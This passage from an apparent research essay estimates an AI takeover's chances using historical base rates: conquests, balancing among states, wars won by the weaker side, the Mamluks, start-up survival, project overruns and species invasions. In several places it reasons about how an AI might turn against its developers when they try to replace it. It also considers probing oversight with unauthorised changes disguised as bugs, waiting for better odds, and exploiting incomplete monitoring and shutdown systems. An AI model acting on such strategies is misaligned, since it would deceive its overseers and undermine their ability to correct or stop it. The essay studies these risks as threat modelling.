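Afonso also failed at times. In 1513 he attacked Aden, which guards the entrance to the Red Sea, and could not take it, although Kokotajlo's essay gives that year as the one when Afonso completed his plan.

Perhaps one in five expeditions succeeded, but Kokotajlo can reply that the two biggest empires in the Americas, the Aztec and the Inca, both fell. The Spaniards used much the same weapons and tactics in Florida, where they failed, as in Mexico, so the target probably made the difference. An empire had a ruler to capture, stores of food, subjects who already paid tribute and neighbours who hated it. The Mapuche of southern Chile had no emperor for the Spaniards to seize, and they kept their independence for more than two centuries.

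In this respect the modern world is more like Chile than Peru, since it has nearly 200 governments and no single ruler. But many countries depend on the same communications networks and cloud computing companies, and an attacker who captured those might not need to capture a ruler.

### How often rivals stop a rising power

We can study conquest more systematically by asking how often threatened states stop a power that is becoming dominant. According to balance-of-power theory, these states join forces against it or build up their own strength, so no state ends up ruling the rest. Someone who expects humanity to unite against an AI is making a similar assumption.

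Balance-of-power theory grew out of modern European history. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) tests it on eight cases from other places and periods, which together cover more than 2,000 years. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) presents the full studies, including those of Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek city-states facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China's Warring States and the Americas from 1400 to 1800.

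They define hegemony as one state's effective control over another's foreign policy, and call a system of states hierarchical if a single power dominates most of it politically and militarily. A state counts as balancing only if it is trying to check a potential hegemon, either by forming alliances or by strengthening itself, for example by copying the leading state's army or tax system. Allying with the strongest power against a local rival does not count.

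If the theory were right, several powers of similar strength would normally coexist. In the eight cases, however, "the brute outcome over and over again is hegemony". The editors' concluding survey, which uses a larger database, finds balanced and unbalanced systems about equally common. *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (Nexon 2009), a review of four books on the subject, also found strong evidence against balance being the normal condition.

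None of this gives a success rate per attempt, because the researchers classified systems and periods rather than individual bids for dominance. Counting bids can give a very different result. *Balancing in Ancient China* points out that rival states balanced successfully against two rising kingdoms, Wei and Qi, and then failed against a third, Qin. Two of these three bids failed, but China still ended up under one ruler because hegemony needed only one success.

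Balancing often fails even when everyone can see the danger. Kaufman and colleagues explain that each state would rather leave the resistance to others, and some join the rising power hoping for a share of the spoils. States may also be unsure which rival is the real threat, and they can help a new hegemon rise by weakening the old one. The rising power can also make separate deals with its opponents or bribe officials inside them. Governments and AI companies that compete with one another could fail to unite against an AI for the same reasons.

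But the hegemons in these studies did not start small. Kaufman and colleagues think hegemony in the premodern world required an effective empire, which an AI without territory or an army does not have. The evidence is more relevant to an AI that already controls a major country or works for the government of one.

These conquerors also took over regions, and nobody has ever ruled the whole world. Readers of Kokotajlo's talk ask why not, if each conquest makes the next one easier. One of them estimates that large premodern empires tended to stop growing at roughly 60 million people. The Mongol Empire reached about 110 million, then broke up in a war of succession within a generation. Distance slowed messages, and heirs fought one another. An AI could send instructions across the world in a fraction of a second and would not grow old, so it might avoid both problems.

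Balancing seems to have worked mainly in Europe, partly because new powers such as Russia and the United States came in from the edges. If an AI tried to take over the whole world, there would be no such newcomers to help, unless people could call on other AIs.

### How often the weaker side wins a war

*How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) covers about 200 wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side had at least five times the other's material power, measured by population and armed forces. The weaker side won about 29 percent of these wars overall, but its success rate rose from 12 percent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 55 percent after 1950.

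Arreguín-Toft attributes the results to how the two sides fought. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's forces, and an indirect one, such as guerrilla war, aims to wear down the enemy's will to fight. When both sides used the same kind of strategy, the stronger side won 76 percent of the time. When one side fought directly and the other indirectly, the weaker side won 63 percent of the time.

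Weaker sides often won these wars by outlasting a foreign army until it went home. North Vietnam defeated the United States this way without conquering any part of it. An AI that wanted lasting control over humanity would have to do what the stronger side was usually trying to do, so neither 29 nor 55 percent can be read as the chance that an outnumbered AI would take over.

The figures may be more useful for understanding what happens after an AI seizes power, when people would be the weaker side. Modern guerrillas have done well against far stronger armies, which is some reason to think people could make it hard for an AI to keep control. But guerrillas often won because the occupier's voters grew tired of the war or the occupier limited its own violence. An AI would have no voters and might not limit its violence.

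### The Mamluks of Egypt

Unlike Cortés, the Mamluks took power from inside the state, as slave soldiers who overthrew the rulers who had bought, trained and armed them. From the ninth century, Muslim rulers bought foreign boys, often Turks from the steppe, because tribal allies had proved unreliable. The boys converted to Islam and spent 10 to 15 years learning to fight and studying Arabic. Their master then freed them and gave them income from land. A Mamluk's sons could not become Mamluks, and his land went back to the state when he died, so no family could build up power over generations.

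In the 1240s, the Egyptian sultan al-Salih Ayyub distrusted his relatives, so he bought about a thousand of these boys and housed them together on an island in the Nile. In 1249 a French crusade landed in Egypt, and al-Salih died during the fighting. His wife and a senior eunuch hid his death and ran the state with the Mamluk commanders, who beat the crusaders and captured the king of France.

When al-Salih's son Turanshah arrived to take the throne, he threatened to purge the senior Mamluks, and in May 1250 they killed him. They first put al-Salih's widow on the throne and then named a boy from the old dynasty as sultan, to make it look as if the dynasty still ruled. The Mamluks ruled for 267 years. Only Mamluks could now recruit and train new Mamluks, so nobody outside the group controlled who joined it.

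The safeguards stopped individual Mamluks from founding dynasties but did not stop the group from acting together. The long training also seems to have made the Mamluks loyal to the man who had bought them, and that loyalty did not pass to his son. The purge then made it dangerous to do nothing, which lowered the attempt threshold, as the threat to Idi Amin did. For people who worry about AI, the obvious parallel is a system that serves its developers well for years, comes to run much of what they depend on, and turns against them when they try to replace it.

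The parallel is limited because the Mamluks were already the best part of the Egyptian army, so they did not beat a stronger opponent. Their success resembles an insider's coup and offers little evidence about an AI that nobody has put in charge of anything. Other slave soldiers did not take the throne. The Janissaries of the Ottoman Empire, for example, deposed several sultans over the centuries but left the dynasty in place. An estimate of how often rulers lose power to forces of this kind would have to include those cases too.

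Another difference makes the comparison too reassuring. Egypt did well under the Mamluks, who defeated a Mongol army in 1260 and made Cairo one of the largest and richest cities of its time. But the Mamluks lived off Egyptian farmers and craftsmen, so they had good reason to keep them alive and working. An AI with enough robots might not need people at all, and people would then have to hope it cared about them for some other reason.

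### Allies, divisions and time

The small forces that won nearly always found allies among the people they were attacking. At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive of the British East India Company had about 3,000 soldiers against an army of roughly 50,000. He had already made a deal with Mir Jafar, one of the opposing commanders, who kept a large part of that army out of the battle. The victory gave the company a hold on Bengal, although the company had sent Clive to set up a modest trading post and keep out of local politics. Narváez had no such allies in Florida, and his few hundred men could not feed themselves despite their European weapons.

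Divisions among the defenders cannot fully explain these conquests, because the invaders were divided too. Cortés fought the men sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's followers later went to war with one another. An Aztec or Inca ruler could in principle have played one group of Spaniards off against another. None managed it, perhaps partly because they had so little time to learn what the Spaniards wanted and which promises they would break.

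The Incas did learn, and a few years after Pizarro's arrival the puppet emperor Manco Inca rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. But by then the Spaniards held the capital with the help of native allies, and he could not retake it. Japan had more warning. When American warships arrived in 1853, its leaders already knew that Britain had defeated China a decade earlier. They bought and copied Western weapons and industry, and no foreign power conquered the country.

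People today have had years of public argument about AI takeover, which is more warning than Moctezuma or the Japanese had. But catching up could be harder for them. The Japanese could learn to build steamships and rifles, whereas people could not learn to think as fast as a superintelligence or make thousands of copies of themselves. To keep up, they would probably need help from other AIs that they could trust more than the rulers of Egypt could trust the Mamluks.

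## Firms: survival, dominance and repeat founders

Governments count new businesses by the million, while records of coups and conquests cover a few hundred cases each. Most of those businesses eventually close, but this is weak evidence that ambitious plans fail, because few of the owners were trying to dominate anything and a business can close without having failed.

### How long new businesses last

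The US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks establishments, which are usually single workplaces. According to LendingTree's *22.1% of New US Businesses Close Within a Year*, which uses the bureau's data up to March 2025, 77.9 percent of new private establishments were still open after one year, 51.4 percent after five years and 34.7 percent after ten. These are three different groups, which opened in the years ending in March 2024, 2020 and 2015.

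The long-run averages are similar. *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026), from the US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, puts average survival between 1994 and 2022 at 49.2 percent after five years and 33.9 percent after ten. The newest businesses may be doing a little worse. Fairlie's *National Report on Early-Stage Entrepreneurship in the United States* (2026) finds that first-year survival in 2025 was slightly lower than in 2024 and also lower than before the pandemic. Florida has had a sharper drop. WFTV's *Florida private-sector business survival rate falls to 45.2%* (2026) reports that 45.2 percent of establishments that opened there in the year to March 2021 lasted five years, down from 49.4 percent of those that opened a year earlier.

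Businesses become less likely to close as they age. About 22 percent close in their first year. In the SBA's averages, 69.5 percent of those that reach five years also reach ten, or about 7 percent closing each year. But only around 13 percent last three decades, according to Sherwood News (2025).

The bureau's data do not show why an establishment closed. The owner may have retired, taken a better job or shut one branch of a healthy company. *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (SBA Office of Advocacy, 2016), an older edition of the SBA's guide, estimates that only about two in three of these closures come from a whole firm closing. Sales are less likely to be mistaken for closures, because the bureau tries to link a business's records when it changes hands (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Business Employment Dynamics*, 2026). But the bureau treats an establishment as dead once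 it has gone a year without employees, so a business counts as a closure even if its owner let the last employee go and carried on alone.

### From surviving to dominating a market

Most founders have modest aims. Chicago Booth's *Women and Minority Investors Are Taking Matters into Their Own Hands* reports that fewer than 15 percent of North American founders expected to need 20 or more employees within five years. A café's closure is therefore weak evidence about an AI's chance of taking over, because the owner probably never meant the café to grow.

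Start-ups with venture capital are a better comparison. Venture capitalists buy part of a young, risky company in the hope that it will become very large. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) covers US start-ups that first received early-stage venture capital between 1985 and 2009. About 55 percent lost money for their investors. Only 6 percent returned more than five times the money invested, but they produced about half of all the returns. These figures rely on estimates of what many of the companies were worth at the end, though a wide range of assumptions gave similar results.

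A few investments did far better than that. In 1999, two venture capital firms each invested $12.5 million in Google. By 2005, one of these stakes was worth more than $4 billion, which is more than 320 times the original investment.

Even experienced investors find it hard to tell which companies will do this. At one successful venture capital firm, the partners scored each start-up when they first invested in it, and the correlation between those scores and the eventual returns was only 0.1 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The partners had already turned away the companies they thought weakest, so they may have been better judges than this suggests. But if people with money at stake learn so little from the details of a business plan, forecasters have reason to start from a base rate.

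The base rate depends heavily on what counts as success. The SBA counts 21,041 US firms with at least 500 employees and about 6.4 million smaller employers, so roughly 1 employer in 305 is large. Most large firms don't dominate a market. Official US statistics divide the economy into about a thousand industries. If each had a different dominant firm, about 1 employer in 6,400 would be dominant.

| What counts as success | Among | Share |
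|---|---|---|
| Staying open for one year | New US establishments | 78% |
| Staying open for five years | New US establishments | 51% |
| Staying open for ten years | New US establishments | 35% |
| Returning over five times the investment | US start-ups with venture capital | 6% |
| Having 500 or more employees | US firms with employees | 0.3% |
| Dominating an industry | US firms with employees | 0.02% at most |
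| Controlling the whole economy | US firms with employees | 0% |

The last three rows are snapshots of existing firms, not success rates per attempt. Large firms tend to outlive small ones, so the share of new firms that ever become large is probably even lower than 0.3 percent. By these figures, employing 500 people is about a hundred times rarer than staying open for ten years, and dominating an industry is at least twenty times rarer than that.

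Anyone who cites the failure rate of firms as evidence about AI therefore has to choose a row of the table. The familiar figure that half of new businesses close within five years would make a takeover look fairly easy, while the bottom row would make it look impossible. A takeover resembles the outcomes near the bottom of the table more than those near the top, but the reasons firms so rarely dominate may not apply to an AI.

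### Founders who have succeeded before

If ability matters much in business, founders who have succeeded once should do better than others the next time. Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship*, using 8,753 founders of 3,796 companies that had received venture capital, nearly all between the mid-1980s and 2000. They counted a company as successful if, by the end of 2007, it had gone public (sold shares on a stock exchange) or filed to do so. This is a demanding standard, though the sample includes the internet boom, when going public was unusually easy.

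After allowing for differences such as industry, year and location, they estimated these chances of success:

- 30.3 percent for founders whose previous company had succeeded
- 21.8 percent for founders whose previous company had failed
- 20.9 percent for first-time founders

*Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital* (Lerner 2010), a summary one of the researchers wrote before the paper appeared, gives 30, 20 and 18 percent instead. In both versions, founders who had failed once did hardly better than beginners, so experience alone seems to have helped little. Founders with a past success were about 1.6 times as likely to succeed as beginners.

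Some of that advantage may come from reputation. Engineers, suppliers and customers hesitate to commit to a new company unless they expect others to do the same, and a founder's record can reassure them. Singh's officers faced a similar problem in working out which side of a coup the others would join. A founder who was only lucky the first time could therefore do better the second time, because people would mistake the luck for skill.

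To separate skill from reputation, Gompers and colleagues split each founder's first result into two parts. The first was market timing, or how well other companies from the same industry and year had done. For example, 52 percent of computer companies founded in 1983 went public, compared with 18 percent of those founded in 1985. The second was how much better or worse the founder had done than these peers, which the researchers treated as a measure of management skill.

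Founders who had timed their first company well, for example by starting a computer company in 1983, also tended to time their next one well, which they would not do if timing were pure luck. Much of this pattern came from a few booms, mainly in internet and biotechnology companies. It was no longer statistically significant after controlling for both the industry and the year of the later company.

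Founders with good timing also went on to manage their next companies better than their direct competitors did. Good managers did not become better at timing, though they should have if general talent were the explanation. The researchers infer that a well-timed first company gave its founder a reputation, which attracted better staff and more customers to the next one. They conclude that skill and reputation both matter, but their evidence for reputation is indirect because they did not measure what employees or customers thought of the founders.

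In the same study, first-time founders had a 20.9 percent chance of success when backed by more experienced venture capitalists and 14.3 percent when backed by less experienced ones. For founders who had already succeeded, the two figures were almost the same, at 32.2 and 31.6 percent. This fits both explanations, because a skilled founder needs less help from investors and a famous one can attract staff and customers without it.

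An AI that had worked well for years could also benefit from its reputation, since people would be more willing to give it money, data and authority. That would help it prepare for a takeover attempt, but most of the benefit would disappear once it openly turned against them. The effect of skill is harder to apply to an AI, because professional investors had backed all the founders in the study, so even the best were probably only slightly more able than the rest.

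### Rivals and laws

Firms rarely dominate, partly because their rivals are about as capable as they are. When one firm develops a better product, others can copy it or hire away the engineers who built it. People could not copy a superintelligence's abilities as easily.

The law also limits how much power a firm can gain. A successful company can take its rivals' customers, but it can't seize their factories or force people to buy from it, and competition authorities can block its mergers or break it up. Even a monopolist has to pay taxes and obey the courts. The zero in the bottom row of the table is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a far more capable firm ignored the law and tried to control everything.

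The British East India Company came closer to a takeover than most firms. It began in 1600 as a group of London merchants, built up its own army in India, far from the courts that restrained it at home, and ruled much of the subcontinent by the early nineteenth century. The British government took over its territories in 1858, after a large rebellion. This is only one case, and an unusually successful one. The French East India Company also had soldiers in India, but it lost to the British.

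But the law protects firms as well as restraining them. A company's rivals can't burn down its offices or lock up its staff, and its founders usually aren't liable for its debts. An AI that openly tried to take over would lose such protections, and people could cut its power and seize its computers.

Most firms also fail without anyone setting out to destroy them. In a US Bank survey that Chicago Booth describes, 82 percent of owners whose small businesses had failed blamed poor cash-flow management. If so many plans fail when nobody is attacking them, a plan that most of humanity opposed could be even harder to carry out. So the comparison with firms understates an AI's chances in some ways and overstates them in others, and we can't tell from business statistics which effect is larger.

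### Why founders try at poor odds

Founders and investors often go ahead with projects that they know will probably fail. Kerr and colleagues explain why with a hypothetical project that costs $110 and has a 1 percent chance of being worth $10,000 and a 99 percent chance of being worth nothing. On average it returns $100, a loss of $10, so nobody should fund it.

Now suppose that a test can identify the more promising projects. One project in ten passes, and those that pass have a 10 percent chance of working, while the rest have none. A project that passes brings in $1,000 on average and costs $110, for an expected profit of $890. Since only one in ten passes, the test is worth running if it costs less than $89 per project.

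If an investor runs a $20 test on 100 such projects, about 90 end after the test, 9 fail after the full investment and 1 succeeds. The investor spends $3,100 and gets back $10,000. The failure rate is 99 percent, but the investor makes a large profit and had good reason to try each project.

These investors have little to lose compared with what they could gain, so their attempt threshold (see the section on coups) is low. An investment that would return 320 times its cost, as Google did, is worth making if its chance of success is above 1 in 320. The threshold has also fallen for many start-ups because testing an idea has become cheaper. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) finds that investors responded by giving a little money to more start-ups, which they were also more likely to abandon. The failure rate can therefore rise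 even if founders are as able as before.

The survival data weakly support the idea that cheap entry leads to more closures. LendingTree finds that information businesses have the highest first-year closure rate of any industry, 28.4 percent, and its analyst blames crowding caused by low startup costs. Over ten years, however, the highest closure rate is in mining, quarrying, and oil and gas extraction, where starting a business can be very expensive.

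If an AI openly tried to take over and failed, its developers would probably shut it down or retrain it. An AI that lost little by waiting would therefore hold out for better odds than founders accept, and its attempt would be more likely to succeed than the record of start-ups suggests.

An AI might still run small tests first, such as making a minor unauthorised change that looked like an ordinary bug to see whether anyone noticed. Counting every such test as a takeover attempt would give a very low success rate. In Kerr and colleagues' example, one in 100 tested projects succeeds, compared with one in ten of those that receive full investment. The second rate is the better guide to what would happen after an AI had committed itself to a takeover.

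## Large projects and the claim that this one is different

An investor can drop a start-up after a cheap test, but the builders of a railway or a nuclear power station must spend most of the money before anyone can use the result. This makes a large project more like an open takeover attempt than a start-up is, because an AI could not easily call off such an attempt halfway. Project planners also write down what they expect in advance, so researchers can compare the plan with the outcome.

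Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning scholar at Oxford, has been making this comparison with his colleagues for more than twenty years. One of them, Alexander Budzier, gives results for more than 22,000 projects in 126 countries in the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026):

- 50 percent finished on budget or below it.
- 8 percent finished on budget and on time.
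- 0.5 percent did both and also delivered the benefits their planners had promised.

The shares have hardly changed as the database has grown. In Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023), Flyvbjerg's co-author puts the first two at just under half and about 8.5 percent, based on some 16,000 projects.

The 0.5 percent success rate does not show that ambitious plans usually fail, because a project misses that standard if it opens a month late. The Sydney Opera House was years late and far over budget, and it is now one of the best-known buildings in the world.

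The test for benefits is also narrower than it sounds. Välilä (2024) points out in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database* that, for transport projects, the data compare the number of users in the first year with the forecast. Suppose that a road is forecast to cost £100 million and bring benefits worth £300 million. If it costs £150 million and a fifth fewer people drive on it than forecast, the benefits might fall to £240 million. The road would miss both targets but still be well worth building. Välilä's simulations show that a project can do more good than harm even with forecast errors as large as those in the database.

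Results also vary by country. In Chapman's study of Swedish roads and railways, the typical cost overrun was only 2.7 percent, and 93 percent of the road projects achieved their intended benefits.

### Frequent disasters and rare ones

Some types of project go wrong far more often than others. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, compared final costs with the budget at the time of the decision to build, after removing inflation, for 11,011 projects of 23 types. Eight of the types are:

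| Type of project | Number | Average overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

Only one of the 41 solar projects went more than 50 percent over budget, but 107 of the 196 nuclear power projects did.

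IT projects go badly over budget less often than rail projects, but their average overrun is higher because a few cost many times what their planners expected. In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) found that, among 4,677 IT projects, the median project came in on budget, while the average cost was 1.8 times the estimate. In the worst case, a job budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000.

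Statisticians call this a long or fat tail. Among the projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the share that cost more than x times the estimate is roughly

(x/2)^−1.3

By this formula, 41 percent of them cost more than four times the estimate, and 5 percent cost more than twenty times the estimate. If overruns followed a bell curve, a twentyfold overrun would almost never happen.

Part of the explanation is that a project can't cost less than nothing, but its cost has no upper limit. Flyvbjerg and colleagues add that the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a fault in one part can force changes in a second, which then break a third. These chain reactions produced the same pattern of costs in a computer simulation, which makes the explanation plausible but does not prove it.

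Solar farms avoid most of this because their builders repeat one simple unit thousands of times, and a faulty panel doesn't force anyone to redesign the rest. Flyvbjerg and colleagues put solar power, wind power, electricity transmission and pipelines in a "modular" group, which had an average overrun of 12 percent, compared with 54 percent for everything else. These four also had the lowest average overruns of the 23 project types, so some gap between the groups was bound to appear. Nobody has an accepted measure of modularity to check the grouping against, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how much modularity helps.

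### The planning fallacy and its remedy

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate the cost, duration and risks of one's own plans and to overestimate their benefits. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who helped to identify the fallacy. Kahneman was on a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel, and its members guessed that they would need 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. The expert realised that about 40 percent had never finished and the others had needed seven to ten years, and also thought this team was slightly worse than average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

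The expert had known these facts all along but had not thought of using them. Reference class forecasting is a procedure for making planners take this outside view. It has three steps:

1. Find a group of finished projects that is large enough for useful statistics but similar enough to the new one.
2. Work out how often those projects overran, and by how much.
3. Use these results to adjust the estimate for the new project.

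Suppose engineers expect a new road to cost £100 million. Flyvbjerg used 172 finished roads as the reference class. Half of them overran their estimates by no more than about 15 percent, and 80 percent by no more than 32 percent. A budget of £115 million therefore gives the new road an even chance of staying within budget, and £132 million an 80 percent chance. The planners should add less only if they have evidence that they estimate costs better than the other roads' planners did.

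Some planners underestimate costs on purpose. Cities that compete for the same government money have a reason to make their projects look cheap, and a better forecasting method doesn't correct a deliberate underestimate. The promoters of a proposed tram line in Edinburgh priced it at about £320 million. In 2004, consultants used Flyvbjerg's figures to warn that it needed £400 million for an 80 percent chance of staying within budget. The city later budgeted £545 million for a line from the airport to Newhaven. According to Railway Gazette's *Edinburgh tram*, a public inquiry put the cost of a shortened version at about £836 million. The Herald reports that the inquiry also found that the company in charge had not followed the official guidance on optimism.

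An AI planning a takeover would not have to persuade a committee to fund it, so it would have less reason than a city to produce a dishonest estimate. It could still make an honest mistake, especially if it had learned to plan from people who make the same mistake.

### Managers who call their project unique

Kahneman's team ignored the expert's figures partly because their project felt different. Flyvbjerg calls planners' tendency to see their project as more unusual than it is uniqueness bias. In *Uniqueness Bias* (2024), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues tested whether this bias is associated with worse results. They asked the managers of 219 finished IT projects from 34 organisations to rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others.

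Each extra rating point was associated with a cost overrun about 5 percentage points higher, so projects rated 10 overran by about 45 points more than those rated 1. The estimated chance of an extreme overrun (76 percent or more) rose from 1 percent at the bottom of the scale to 37 percent at the top. The researchers had usable cost data for only 167 of the projects. They found no significant link between the rating and delays or missed benefits, for which they had even less data.

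*The Uniqueness Trap*, a later version for managers by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, compared the 59 projects that managers had rated 7 or more for uniqueness with 6,219 others. It found that in every case the same organisation or industry had already done something similar. One manager had given the top rating to the installation of a standard warehouse program in the Czech Republic. The company had already installed it in nearly 1,000 other places, but never in that country.

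The survey can't establish that the belief caused the overruns. The managers gave their ratings after the projects had ended, and those whose projects had gone badly may have preferred to think of them as special cases. Difficult projects may also feel more unusual and cost more. Managers did tend to give higher ratings to projects with complex processing, shifting requirements or many unknowns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that none of these features helped predict extreme overruns once they had taken the ratings into account. But only roughly 27 projects, about 16 percent, had extreme overruns, which is too few to separate several overlapping causes with much confidence.

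### Is a superintelligence a special case?

People who say that a superintelligence is unprecedented, and that we therefore can't learn anything about it from past failure rates, sound a little like the manager in the Czech Republic. The survey gives some reason to distrust them, because experienced people said that their projects had no precedent and were wrong in all 59 cases. Feeling that a case is unique is therefore poor evidence that it is, and a poor reason to ignore past cases.

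Flyvbjerg and colleagues advise managers who can't find a similar project to break the project into parts and look for precedents for each. Much of an AI takeover would have precedents too. People have stolen money, broken into computer networks, bribed officials and seized governments, with records of success and failure for each, even if no one has combined them on a world scale.

But the survey included no project that really did differ in kind, so it provides no evidence about what happens in such a case. All the projects had human managers of fairly ordinary ability who wrongly thought their task was new, whereas the argument about superintelligence is mainly about who carries out the task. If a manager really could think a thousand times faster than any earlier manager, the company's past overruns would be a much worse guide to how that manager's project would go.

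Flyvbjerg accepts that the outside view can miss outcomes beyond all precedent, and that reference classes are harder to choose for unfamiliar technologies. Forecasters sometimes borrow a class from other kinds of project. For example, nobody has yet built a commercial fusion power plant, so planners use the record of other very large projects. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) questions whether that record applies to fusion, but calls this the only practical way to correct cost estimates based on evidence.

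In the early 2000s, Sweden needed to estimate the cost of dismantling its nuclear power plants, which no country had done on that scale. Flyvbjerg first said that he couldn't help. A Swedish official then suggested using Flyvbjerg's overrun figures for roads, railways, bridges and tunnels as a minimum, without assuming that the projects were alike. People have built such things for centuries, so the risk of overruns in a much less familiar job should be at least as high.

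The data on large projects can't provide a minimum failure rate for AI takeover. The Swedish argument worked because the people dismantling the reactors would be no more capable than the people who had built the roads. If an AI were likewise no more capable than the people who build nuclear power plants, its takeover attempts should fail at least as often as those plants go badly over budget, because taking over the world is harder than building one. But with a superintelligence, both the task and the planner are far outside the record, and the planner's greater ability could offset the task's greater difficulty.

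### How a takeover differs from a bridge

An overrun is a failure to meet a forecast, and most late projects still get built. A city that has dug half a tunnel usually finds the money for the rest. We can't calculate the completion rate from the database, because the IT figures, which make up almost half of the cost data, leave out abandoned projects. Still, the share of projects that are eventually finished must be far higher than the 8 percent that meet both budget and schedule.

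The figure that better fits an AI depends on how much delay its plan could survive. An AI that could hide for years might recover from mistakes, as a railway project that runs late can still be finished. One that had to act before its developers replaced it would have a fixed deadline, like the organisers of the Olympic Games. They can't postpone the opening ceremony when work falls behind, so they pay for extra workers, which may be one reason the Games go so far over budget. An AI without extra money or computers might miss its deadline.

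Like firms, projects mostly go wrong without anyone trying to wreck them. An AI attempting a takeover would face people looking for ways to stop it, so in this respect the record of projects also makes a takeover look too easy. Longer plans also tend to succeed less often, which matters for an attempt that might take months or years.

But the record of large projects gives reason to doubt the plans of an AI's opponents as well as the AI's own. Developers have to build systems for monitoring an AI and shutting it down, and they make promises about when these will be ready and how well they will work. If developers are as optimistic as other planners, some of these defences will be missing or incomplete when an AI makes its attempt.

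An AI might avoid some of the usual causes of failure by preparing more carefully. Budzier estimates that most projects spend 3 to 5 percent of their cost on planning, while the rare ones that meet all their targets spend 20 to 30 percent. An AI would need fewer resources to think than to act, so it could plan for far longer than a construction company can.

An AI could also try to build its plan from many small, repeated steps, making it more like a solar farm than a nuclear power plant. Repeated work gets cheaper and more reliable with practice. The cost of solar panels, for example, has fallen by about 20 percent each time total production has doubled. An AI could practise breaking into copies of common software thousands of times, then use the same method on many targets. Thousands of copies of the AI could each do a small part of the work, and the rest could carry on if a few were lost.

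This would work only if one failure didn't lead to others. One captured copy of an AI could show investigators what the other copies were doing and how to find them, whereas a broken solar panel doesn't reveal where the others are. Copies would also share the same flaws, so a trick that defeated one might defeat them all. And an AI could not rehearse openly turning against people, because a realistic rehearsal would warn them.

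## Species: newcomers, invasions and extinctions

The people who led coups, founded companies and built railways were about as intelligent as the people around them. The spread of humans into new continents was more like the arrival of a superintelligence, because the animals there could not plan or make tools nearly as well. Some people take this as a warning about AI. Others answer that mosquitoes and rats have survived everything humans have done to get rid of them.

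More than 99 percent of the species that ever lived are extinct, but this mostly reflects how long life has existed. If a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, its chance of dying out in any century is about 1 in 10,000, yet almost every species from a hundred million years ago is gone. Asteroids, volcanoes and changes in climate killed many of them, and some evolved into later species, so the 99 percent figure doesn't measure how often one species pushes out another. Better evidence comes from species that people have moved to new places, and from what happened to large animals and other kinds of humans when our species arrived.

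### How often newcomers establish themselves

Ecologists call a species introduced if people have released it, or let it escape, outside its native range. It is established once it maintains a population in the wild, and invasive once it has also spread well beyond where it arrived. Some researchers reserve "invasive" for species that do harm.

In the 1990s, the British ecologists Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter popularised the tens rule, which holds that about 10 percent of introduced species establish themselves and about 10 percent of those become invasive, or about one introduced species in a hundred. *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining* (Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues, 2012) describes a version with an earlier step, in which about 10 percent of the species that people transport get into the wild, so about one transported species in a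 thousand becomes invasive.

Animals with backbones do far better than this. Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, looked at all the mammals, birds and freshwater fish native to either continent. About half of those that people took across the Atlantic established themselves, and about half of those spread. Jeschke (2008), in *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds*, found even higher rates for mammals worldwide. The last column of this table multiplies the two before it:

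| Group | Introduced species that establish | Established species that become invasive | Introduced species that become invasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tens rule | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Vertebrates, Europe and North America | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Birds, worldwide | 50% | 34% | 17% |
| Mammals, worldwide | 79% | 63% | 50% |

The rule has done poorly in other tests too. Jeschke and colleagues collected 74 of them and counted a result as support if it fell between 5 and 20 percent, the range Williamson suggested. Only 28 percent of the tests supported the rule, and most of that support came from plants and invertebrates. *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems* (Pfadenhauer and Bradley, 2024) used data on more than 12,000 plant species. A summary from their research centre, NE CASC's *Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (2024), proposes a "twenties rule" instead, because between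 17 and 25 percent of established plants become invasive on average. The rate reaches 33 percent on tropical islands and falls to about 7 percent in some mainland areas.

These rates are probably too high, because many failures go unrecorded. For example, a few parrots may escape and die in their first winter without anyone noticing. The ecologist Daniel Simberloff and his co-authors argue that tests of the tens rule are inadequate without such cases. According to *Invasion dynamics of super invaders*, a mathematical study of how populations spread, 744 of 1,466 recorded bird introductions failed, a success rate of 49 percent. If there was one unrecorded failure for every recorded one, the true rate is 33 percent. For the true rate to be 10 percent, there would have to be nearly eight unrecorded failures for every recorded one.

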